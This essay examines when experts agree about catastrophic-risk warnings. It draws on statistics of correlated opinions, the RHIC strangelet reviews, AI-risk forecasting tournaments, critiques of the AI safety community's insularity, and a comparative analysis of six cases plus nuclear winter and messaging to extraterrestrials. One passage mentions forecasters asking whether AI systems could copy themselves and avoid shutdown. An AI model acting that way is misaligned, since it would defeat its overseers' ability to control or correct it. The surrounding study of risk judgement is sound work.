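Suppose several people estimate the same quantity, and each is typically wrong by the same amount. If their errors are unrelated, many of them cancel in the average. If people tend to err in the same direction, the shared part of the error remains however many people join in. A standard statistical formula gives the effective number of opinions:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

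Here n is the number of people and r is the average correlation between their judgements, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always move together. The formula gives the number of independent people whose average would be equally reliable. It follows from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average typically strays. If n independent judgements each have variance v, their average has variance v/n. Correlation multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r, which is equivalent to dividing n by that amount.

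| Group | Average correlation (r) | Effective number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 38 signers, as in the mirror-life article | 0.05 | about 13 |
| 38 signers | 0.3 | about 3 |
| 2,778 respondents, as in the 2023 survey of AI researchers | 0.3 | still about 3 |

The correlations are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for these groups. As a group grows, its effective number approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.3 a million respondents would count as about 3.3 independent ones. Adding one equally competent outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise the effective number by one, provided the average gave that person enough weight.

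The formula leaves out several things. It doesn't distinguish correlated errors, which do harm, from agreement among people who have all seen the same good evidence, such as chemists' agreement about chlorine and ozone. It also treats everyone as equally competent. Comparing a group's members with one another won't reveal a bias they all share. Most importantly, the formula applies to estimates, but a warning is also an argument. If one immunologist found a fatal mistake in the case against mirror bacteria, that would matter more than all 38 signatures.

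Researchers can try to reduce the correlation between experts' answers by asking them not to defer to others. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked this of safety researchers, who were to answer from their own picture of the world. Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, seems to adjust his estimate to allow for colleagues who are less worried. This may well make his estimate more accurate, but it then counts for less as an independent opinion.

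### The physicists who reviewed a collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start a collider that would smash gold nuclei together, and some people feared it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them, but according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, his reply seems to have started a second scare. He mentioned, apparently as an afterthought, that the collisions might produce strangelets, lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. A strangelet of the wrong kind could convert every nucleus it touched into the same matter until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but reporters began asking about it.

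The laboratory had four physicists review the danger. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) lists Wilczek among them, so he helped judge a possibility he had made public himself. Few people were better qualified, and he later won a Nobel Prize for work on the force that would hold a strangelet together.

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explained in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that a disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it to last long enough to matter, the collider to be able to make those lumps, and the lumps to carry a negative charge. Specialists thought each of these four conditions unlikely. The reviewers also pointed out that cosmic rays have struck the Moon with similar violence for billions of years, including about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei, without destroying it.

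A second group, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, used the rate at which stars explode to calculate that the risk was at most two in a hundred million, the figure Adrian Kent turned into 120 expected deaths. Their paper, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, concluded that the collider was safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, mostly examined what the risk estimates proved rather than the physics behind them. The first version of the Brookhaven review gave several upper limits on the chance of catastrophe, depending on the assumptions. One was about one in 10,000, which the reviewers said still left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, they removed the phrase and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. Kent understood that the American government had approved the experiment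 partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

He later guessed how such able people had made the mistake.

1. If the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The chance of the Moon surviving would then be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero.
2. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster.
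3. If the collider's chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the Moon would be about one. The Moon would survive with probability e⁻¹, or 37%.
4. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence against a risk of one in 10,000, which is far too high for an experiment that could kill everyone.

The other group made a related slip when it said its limit made the collider safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and a limit of two in a hundred million per run allows one expected catastrophe over that time.

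Kent wanted experts and the public to agree on acceptable limits before anyone calculated the risk of a particular experiment. He thought researchers should then check whether the experiment met those limits, well in advance and with help from experts who had no stake in it. As an example, he started from British rules on nuclear waste, which do not allow a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. A catastrophe would kill about a billion times as many, so a consistent limit would be a billion times lower, or one in 10¹⁵ a year.

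Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN, the European physics laboratory, had discussed a looser rule. They suggested that an artificial risk might be acceptable if it was smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent answered that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. He didn't expect everyone to agree on a single figure, and he conceded that strict limits might prevent some interesting experiments. The leader of CERN's review panel, De Rújula, thought it "absurd" to multiply a tiny probability by the world's population.

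The reviewers could fairly reply that they had never depended on the argument about the Moon. Jaffe and colleagues considered basic physics enough to rule out a disaster, and Kent accepted that the true risk might be exactly zero. The insiders were probably right about strangelets, but they misjudged what their own limits on the risk showed. Kent was a theoretical physicist who could follow the argument and had no part in the experiment. He wasn't entirely detached, because CERN, which was planning similar collisions, had helped fund his work. Someone outside physics would have had no such tie, but might not have noticed the problem with the argument about the Moon.

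### A tournament between specialists and outsiders

AI has no equivalent of the Moon, so outsiders have less evidence to check. The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument alone could bring specialists and outsiders to agree. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurately predicting near-term events.

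*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the main stages. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in groups of their own kind, and then joined mixed groups and forecast again. Most spent dozens of hours on it. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward good forecasts, so for distant questions they scored participants on how well they predicted one another's answers. They also gave prizes for persuasive written reasons.

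The medians for AI come from Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, and the medians for all causes come from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Extinction here includes a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe is an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
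|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The AI rows include only the about 30 AI specialists. The two sides disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and few people changed their minds.

Timing explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The specialists' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%, so most of the disagreement was about what such systems would do. Some of it may reflect general outlook more than knowledge of machine learning, because people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war.

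Neither group's judges were independent of one another. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But superforecasters are also a small social group who often discuss forecasts with one another. They were better than the specialists at predicting other people's answers, and Hadshar notes that this advantage came from predicting other superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, as people would if they mostly talked to those who agreed with them.

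The format may also have kept people apart. Some participants later blamed slow written comments, and about half of the specialists dropped out.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people, recruited because they disagreed about the danger from AI. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were specialists who worried about AI, recommended by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. They read, wrote and talked by video for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned specialist spent 31.

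The worriers' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worriers who lowered their estimates said they did so because of growing public and political attention to AI. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

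Participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to large animals after humans arrived. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with median chances of 40% and 30% that AI would do severe harm, including harms short of extinction.

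For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Following people whose reasoning has proved reliable can be sensible, but a change of opinion can then spread through a group without each member finding a new reason for it, making their judgements correlated.

### Who has been right so far?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Specialists and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which specialists had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI measures, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters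 9.7%.

Over all the settled questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the specialists were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The specialists seem to have expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

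People who did well on these questions were no more or less worried about extinction than people who did badly, so the results can't show whose estimate for 2100 to trust. They do weaken the sceptics' argument that technology changes slowly, but not their argument that killing everyone would be difficult.

Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, as we would expect if some of the errors were independent, but the median did not clearly beat extending the current trend.

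### Is the AI safety community too closed?

Sociologists argue that people who warn about AI are not independent judges, because they learned to think about it together. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) describe an "epistemic community" in AI safety, a concept Peter Haas applied to ozone scientists. The paper examines four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. In its account, these activities spread the community's moral beliefs along with its factual claims, and recruits carry both into companies, universities and government.

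In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that many members of the AI safety community came from a few disciplines, read the same books and posted work on forums without peer review. The community also had its own charities, think tanks and polling organisations, she said. If the same network funds the research, trains the researchers and surveys opinion about the results, these apparently separate sources may be little more independent than a single source.

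Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has spent more than $205 million on AI since January 2024, and that researchers and funders often share offices, friends and homes in a few cities. Some researchers told the AI professor David Krueger that they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues because everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the network funds at least some criticism of itself.

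Members have a reasonable defence. For years most academics dismissed the subject as fringe, so people who took it seriously had to build their own institutions. Journals and conferences are also slow, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Many machine-learning researchers outside the safety community also publish before review.

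The defence explains why the community is closed, but the community's claims still lack scrutiny. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds directly to Ahmed and colleagues by proposing that researchers be required to share their materials publicly, document their methods and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems. The community could stay tightly knit as long as outsiders could check its claims. This would work well for experiments on existing models, but less well for the argument about future systems, because outsiders could read every document and still have nothing to test.

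The critics also form a community. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or on AI ethics, which deals mainly with present harms such as bias. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field. Ahmed, the safety community's best-known ethnographer, specialises in AI ethics among other subjects, and so is not quite an uninvolved expert either. The separation may be less complete than that, because about half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. The study also left out preprints and forum posts, where much safety work appears.

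A closed group can be right, so none of this shows that the warnings are false. But agreement within the community should count for less than one would expect from its size. Hinton and Bengio's concern counts for more than another member's because they built their reputations in mainstream AI research.

### Is a Nobel laureate evidence?

The mirror-life organisers asked immunologists, ecologists and microbiologists to find a flaw in the argument before publishing it. The organisers of the AI statements asked people to sign a text. Signatures from Hinton, Bengio and Sam Altman made the extinction statement front-page news, but signers did not have to test any step of the argument first.

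An endorsement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the person would have withheld it if the claim were false. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose you think an argument has a 50% chance of being sound. A famous scientist who generally favors caution might sign a warning 60% of the time if the argument were sound and 50% of the time if it weren't, so the signature should raise your confidence to only about 55%. Now suppose an immunologist looks hard for a flaw, and would find none 90% of the time if the argument were sound but only 30% of the time if it weren't. If the immunologist finds none, your confidence should rise to 75%.

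The mirror-life method did not fully meet this standard, because David Relman consulted colleagues he trusted, and people who trust each other often think alike. The method would also be harder to apply to AI, because no established science covers how a superintelligent system would behave. But some steps in the argument fall within other fields. Power engineers could judge whether people would be able to cut off an AI's electricity, and epidemiologists could judge whether a pathogen could kill everyone. The sceptics and worriers of 2023 disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone, and neither forecasting skill nor expertise in machine learning is the best qualification for judging that.

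Nobel laureates have also signed opposing statements. In the 2014 dispute over gain-of-function research, Richard Roberts signed the Cambridge group's statement and Peter Doherty signed the rival group's. Roberts won his prize for discovering that genes can be split into separate segments, and Doherty won his for work on how the immune system recognises infected cells. Neither discovery helps much in estimating how often laboratory workers infect themselves, which was one of the numbers in dispute.

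A prizewinner's opinion counts as evidence on the steps of the argument that they know about. Jack Szostak studies how the first cells might have formed, so his opinion on mirror-image molecules carries weight, but he has no special authority on how an invasive species spreads. A prizewinner's fame can also help by persuading the right specialists to read the argument, as Paul Crutzen's did for solar geoengineering. Crutzen's knowledge of atmospheric chemistry bears directly on what particles do in the stratosphere, but it gave him no special authority on whether governments could be trusted to control those particles.

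## Can six cases show which explanation is right?

Each of the five drivers explains some of the six cases well. Money fits the AI case, a clear mechanism fits ozone, and checks by uninvolved experts fit mirror life. To find out whether any driver holds more widely, we have to code all five in every case by the same rule and look for exceptions.

### Coding the cases

Circumstances change, so each case needs a date. The table takes ozone in 1988, when the Ozone Trends Panel reported, and recombinant DNA in 1975, at Asilomar. It takes the other four as they stand in late 2026. A case gets a "yes" under these rules:

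- **High stakes:** companies earn more than $1 billion a year from the technology, in today's money.
- **Clear mechanism:** the experts involved have checked most steps on the path to harm against established science.
- **Visible harm:** people have observed something that most experts accept as an early stage of the feared harm.
- **Insular field:** most of the people who worked out the case for danger share one training, funder or social circle.
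- **Uninvolved support:** experts with no stake in the verdict have checked part of the warning, and most of them back it.
- **Agreement on the danger:** at least four in five competent experts accept a specific way in which the technology could cause the catastrophe. Being unable to rule one out doesn't count.
- **Agreement on the response:** at least four in five agree on the main restriction that the warning calls for.

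| Case | High stakes | Clear mechanism | Visible harm | Insular field | Uninvolved support | Agree on danger | Agree on response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Recombinant DNA | no | no | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Mirror organisms | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gain-of-function research | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | no |
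| Solar geoengineering | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Artificial intelligence | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

Nobody surveyed the experts in most of these cases, so whether four in five agreed is usually a judgement. The "no" for agreement on the danger of AI is a close call. In Field's survey, 77% of experts thought catastrophic risks deserved researchers' concern, just short of the 80% threshold, though a person can be concerned about a risk without accepting any particular account of how it would happen.

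### What Mill and Ragin would do with the table

In 1843 the English philosopher John Stuart Mill described two ways of finding causes by comparing cases. One, the method of agreement, is to look for what cases with the same outcome have in common. A factor missing from any of these cases can't be necessary for the outcome. For example, biologists agreed that mirror organisms were dangerous without seeing any harm from them, so visible harm isn't necessary for agreement.

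Mill's method of difference compares two cases that have different outcomes but are alike in every other respect except one. In the table, recombinant DNA and AI differ only in economic stakes, and experts agreed on a response only to recombinant DNA. This would suggest that economic stakes were the reason if the table included every relevant difference, but it leaves some out. For example, Berg could fit most of the leading people in his field into one conference centre, and nobody could do that with AI researchers. History rarely supplies pairs that match as closely as Mill's method requires.

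The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) in 1987 to study causes that work in combination. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research* (Rubinson and Ragin, 2025) describes the procedure.

1. The researcher codes each case as a combination of conditions, as in the table above.
2. A "truth table" lists every possible combination. Five yes-or-no conditions give 2⁵, or 32, rows.
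3. The researcher looks for rows whose cases have different outcomes. These are contradictions, and they suggest a coding mistake or a missing condition.
4. When two rows have the same outcome and differ in one condition, that condition made no difference in that setting, and the researcher drops it.

A condition is necessary if every case with the outcome has it, and sufficient if every case with it has the outcome. The next table shows how often each holds. It reverses stakes and insularity because people expect them to prevent agreement.

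| Condition | Danger: agreed cases that have it | Danger: cases with it that agreed | Response: agreed cases that have it | Response: cases with it that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Clear mechanism | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Visible harm | 1 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Field not insular | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
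| Uninvolved support | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Rubinson and Ragin call a condition "almost always necessary" only if more than 90% of the cases where experts agreed have it. A clear mechanism and an open field each meet this standard for agreement on the danger, and each is also sufficient. Low stakes are neither necessary nor sufficient. Experts agreed about CFCs despite a large industry, and they had not agreed that recombinant DNA was dangerous in 1975, when it had no industry.

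The same four cases have both a clear mechanism and an open field, so the table can't show their separate effects. Uninvolved support never appears without a clear mechanism, perhaps because outsiders can check a warning only once someone has made its steps clear. If so, one driver partly causes the other. Baumgartner argues in *Detecting Causal Chains in Small-N Data* that QCA gives wrong results for this kind of data.

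Looking at ozone at an earlier date helps test whether expert agreement depends on visible harm. In 1976 most atmospheric chemists already accepted that CFCs threatened ozone, though nobody had observed any loss. Among the conditions being compared, ozone in 1976 differs from ozone in 1988 only in visible harm, and from mirror organisms only in economic stakes. Experts agreed on the danger in all three cases, so neither visible harm nor economic stakes changed whether they agreed in these comparisons.

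None of the five drivers explains agreement on the response. Visible harm appears sufficient only because ozone is the one case that has it. Mirror organisms and solar geoengineering have the same five codes but different outcomes, so only half the cases in their row of the truth table show agreement. That is well below the 80% that Rubinson and Ragin suggest as a minimum when the cases are fields, organisations or other groups.

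The missing condition may be whether experts can avoid the danger without giving up much that they want. CFCs had substitutes, biologists could use weakened bacteria, and chemists don't need mirror organisms to make mirror drugs. Supporters of the other three technologies see no adequate substitute. This condition matches the response column in all six cases, but it was easy to find with the responses already known, so it needs to be tested on other cases.

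### Changing one cell

The weakest code in the table is probably the "no" for whether experts agree on how to respond to solar geoengineering. Mirror organisms get a "yes" because experts agree that nobody should make one, even though they dispute research on the mirror ribosome. Experts also dispute research on geoengineering, but 80% of the climate scientists in the Süddeutsche Zeitung poll opposed using it. By the standard applied to mirror life, that could count as agreement.

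If we change this cell to "yes", the contradiction disappears and the failed explanation becomes promising. Uninvolved support is then sufficient for agreement on the response in all three cases that have it. Gain-of-function research then differs from both mirror organisms and geoengineering only in lacking uninvolved support, and it is the only one of the three without agreement.

One reason to keep the "no" is that the scientists warning about mirror organisms want a lasting ban, while many climate scientists reject geoengineering only for now. Of the IPCC scientists who answered Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger's question, 52% favoured geoengineering in an emergency. But a finding that depends on whether we keep the "no" is unreliable.

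The result for the danger also depends on how the AI field is coded. Most AI researchers don't belong to the close-knit safety community, so someone could reasonably code the field as open. An open field would then no longer be sufficient for agreement, and a clear mechanism would be the only driver without an exception.

### How much can six cases show?

The six cases fill only five of the 32 rows, because two share a row. Whether experts would agree in the other 27 combinations is a guess. For instance, no case combines high stakes and a clear mechanism with an insular field, so the table doesn't show whether experts would agree about such a technology.

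With only six cases, a perfect match can easily be luck. If someone filled in a driver's column by tossing a coin for each case, it would match the danger column one time in 64 and the response column equally often. With five such drivers, the chance that at least one perfectly matches either column is about 15%. The real odds of a false match are higher, because anyone who codes these cases already knows how they came out.

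All six cases are also famous, and people tend to remember warnings that led to a treaty, a moratorium or a long quarrel. A warning that specialists examined and dropped within a month leaves little trace. If many of these forgotten warnings had clear mechanisms, quick dismissal may be the most common result for warnings with clear mechanisms.

Comparing cases also assumes that they are independent, but people carried lessons from one to the next. Asilomar became a model for later disputes, and David Relman worked on both gain-of-function research and mirror life. Biologists may have agreed quickly about mirror organisms partly because they had just watched virologists fail to agree, a possible influence that the table has no column for.

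The youngest case, mirror organisms, may still change, since the public warning is only two years old and opinion on recombinant DNA reversed within six years of the 1974 letter. If experiments showed that immune systems recognise enough of a mirror bacterium to kill it, the case would lose its "yes" for agreement on the danger. Rubinson and Ragin stress that even a clean result only describes a pattern, and that researchers have to establish causes within each case.

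### Politics and time

Political division is a serious alternative to the five drivers. Gain-of-function research became a partisan subject in the United States after Covid-19. Fear of secret weather control has led American states to consider or pass bans on geoengineering. AI companies now expect to win or lose government favour over their views on safety. There was no comparable party divide over recombinant DNA in 1975, and there is none over mirror organisms today. Some people who disliked regulation opposed action on ozone, but the Reagan administration still helped to negotiate the treaty. Political division therefore matches disagreement on the response in all six cases, and none of the five drivers does.

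The order of events suggests that politics did not start these disputes, though it has probably made them harder to end. Virologists and their critics published rival statements in 2014, six years before Covid-19. Climate scientists were arguing about geoengineering research well before the Florida law. AI researchers gave widely different odds of catastrophe in 2023, when far fewer politicians were paying attention.

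Time is another candidate, since experts may simply need years to work through a warning. The six cases seem to show the opposite.

| Case | First prominent warning | Years to agreement on the response, or years without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 2 |
| Mirror organisms | 2024 | 2 |
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | 14 |
| Gain-of-function research | 2011 | 15, still open |
| Solar geoengineering | 2008 | 18, still open |
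| Artificial intelligence | 1951 | 75, still open |

The neat order is mostly an effect of how we count. We stop counting the years when experts agree but keep counting while they disagree, so open disputes will tend to look old whatever the cause. The starting dates are also debatable. Agreement on mirror organisms took 34 years instead of two if we count from the chemists' brief warning in 1992. Starting the AI dispute with Turing is debatable because he wrote long before anyone could test his worry on a capable machine.

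The ozone case suggests that what happens during the wait matters more than its length. Scientists spent fourteen years measuring reaction rates and the air. Gain-of-function researchers have had about as long, but they still have little data on how often laboratory workers infect themselves.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Three warnings outside the six cases offer a further test. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the physicist Edward Teller raised the oldest at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. He warned that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere burned.

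For the reaction to spread, each newly heated region has to gain more energy from fusion than it loses. Hot electrons lose energy quickly as radiation, which escapes through the air. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the two rates in a 1946 report, assuming the more dangerous possibility wherever they were unsure. In the abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they concluded that radiation losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions". The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, which no bomb then under consideration could reach. They still wanted more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

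Later calculations removed most of the remaining doubt. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood found that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. The oceans would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and a 20-million-megaton explosion to start the reaction. Physicists now agree that a nuclear weapon can't ignite the atmosphere.

This case helps to separate the two drivers that tied. The wartime physicists worked in secret, in a very insular group, and still largely agreed, so an open field can't be necessary for agreement. The clear-mechanism explanation still fits, but only if we revise it, because the physicists agreed that there was no danger. A clear mechanism seems to help experts agree on whether a danger is real, including when they conclude that it isn't, as they also did at Falmouth.

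### Would a nuclear war bring winter?

Nuclear winter is a harder test. In 1983 a group that included the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that smoke from burning cities could rise above the rain clouds, stay there for years and block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) follows the chain from the choice of targets through fires, smoke, climate and ecosystems to effects on society, and finds that uncertainty grows at every step. Its committee ran no models of its own and did not link any particular war to an outcome.

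Experts largely agree that a great deal of soot in the stratosphere would cool the Earth. Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) describes a June 2026 meeting where speakers reported that in some scenarios the cooling exceeds that of the last ice age. Experts disagree about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. According to the researcher Florian Jehn's review in Existential Crunch, *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, this depends on how much of a modern city would burn, and existing estimates run from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed". Few groups work on the question, and many of the studies use the same model data.

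*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025) reports that scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at the American laboratories that design nuclear weapons generally doubt it. The weapons laboratories have a reason to prefer the milder forecast, because threatening to strike first makes less sense if a country's own attack could starve its people. Teller, who worked at one of these laboratories, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Ross plainly sympathises with the civilian scientists but accepts that many of the uncertainties are real. Politics was part of this dispute from the beginning, so it explains this disagreement better than it explains any of the six cases.

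Nuclear winter also exposes a weakness in the rule for deciding whether a mechanism is clear. If experts need to have checked only most of the steps, nuclear winter has a clear mechanism, but experts still disagree about it, so a clear mechanism isn't sufficient for agreement. A stricter rule could require that experts have checked every decisive step. Nuclear winter's mechanism would then be unclear, which fits the theory, but so would the mechanism for mirror organisms, because nobody has tested a whole mirror cell against an immune system. Experts agree about that danger anyway, so a clear mechanism would no longer be necessary for agreement.

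The United Nations has appointed a panel of 21 scientists, and Ross expects its report in 2027. The panel includes Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories, according to New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact*. The two camps have rarely worked together, so the panel may show whether they can agree on the soot.

### Should anyone message the stars?

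Some astronomers want to send messages to possible civilisations around other stars, and others fear that a hostile one might reply by attacking. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) sets out both arguments. Supporters think other civilisations may be waiting for someone else to speak first. Critics argue from game theory that if total destruction outweighs any benefit of contact, the safest choice is to listen and stay silent. The critics' argument holds only if a civilisation exists, can reach us and might be hostile, and nobody has evidence on any of these points. According to AI Impacts, supporters also argue that such a civilisation could probably detect our ordinary radio signals anyway.

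Astronomers have argued since about 2005 over whether to send messages to extraterrestrials, and they still disagree. A committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted principles for sending messages in 2007, but the academy never adopted them. In 2015, 28 scientists and business leaders asked for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more. The Space Review quoted their statement that "we know nothing of ETI's [extraterrestrial intelligence's] intentions and capabilities". SETI scientist Dan Werthimer claimed that 98% of astronomers and researchers in the field shared his opposition to sending messages, but NASA Watch asked for a reference.

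They have come closer to agreeing about replies. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) asks researchers who detect a signal not to answer before international consultations. A footnote excludes unprompted messages. Michael Garrett, who chairs the committee behind the declaration, told Cooper, in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* (2026), that the committee would surely advise against replying and see little use in sending messages. No policy limits who may transmit.

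The lack of agreement on the danger of messaging fits the unclear mechanism. The response is harder to explain. Astronomers never agreed to stop transmitting, whereas biologists stopped their recombinant DNA experiments within months, even though this case has the same five codes as recombinant DNA in 1975: low stakes, an unclear mechanism, no visible harm, a small field and no clear backing from outsiders. Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016), which is critical of messaging, even cites the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as an example of scientists consulting widely about a new technology.

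The condition suggested earlier, that experts can avoid the danger without giving up much, doesn't explain the difference either. Many astronomers would lose little if they kept listening for signals without sending any. Berg's committee may have succeeded because nearly everyone who could do the experiments depended on the same few funders and journals, whereas anyone with access to a powerful enough transmitter can send a message to the stars.
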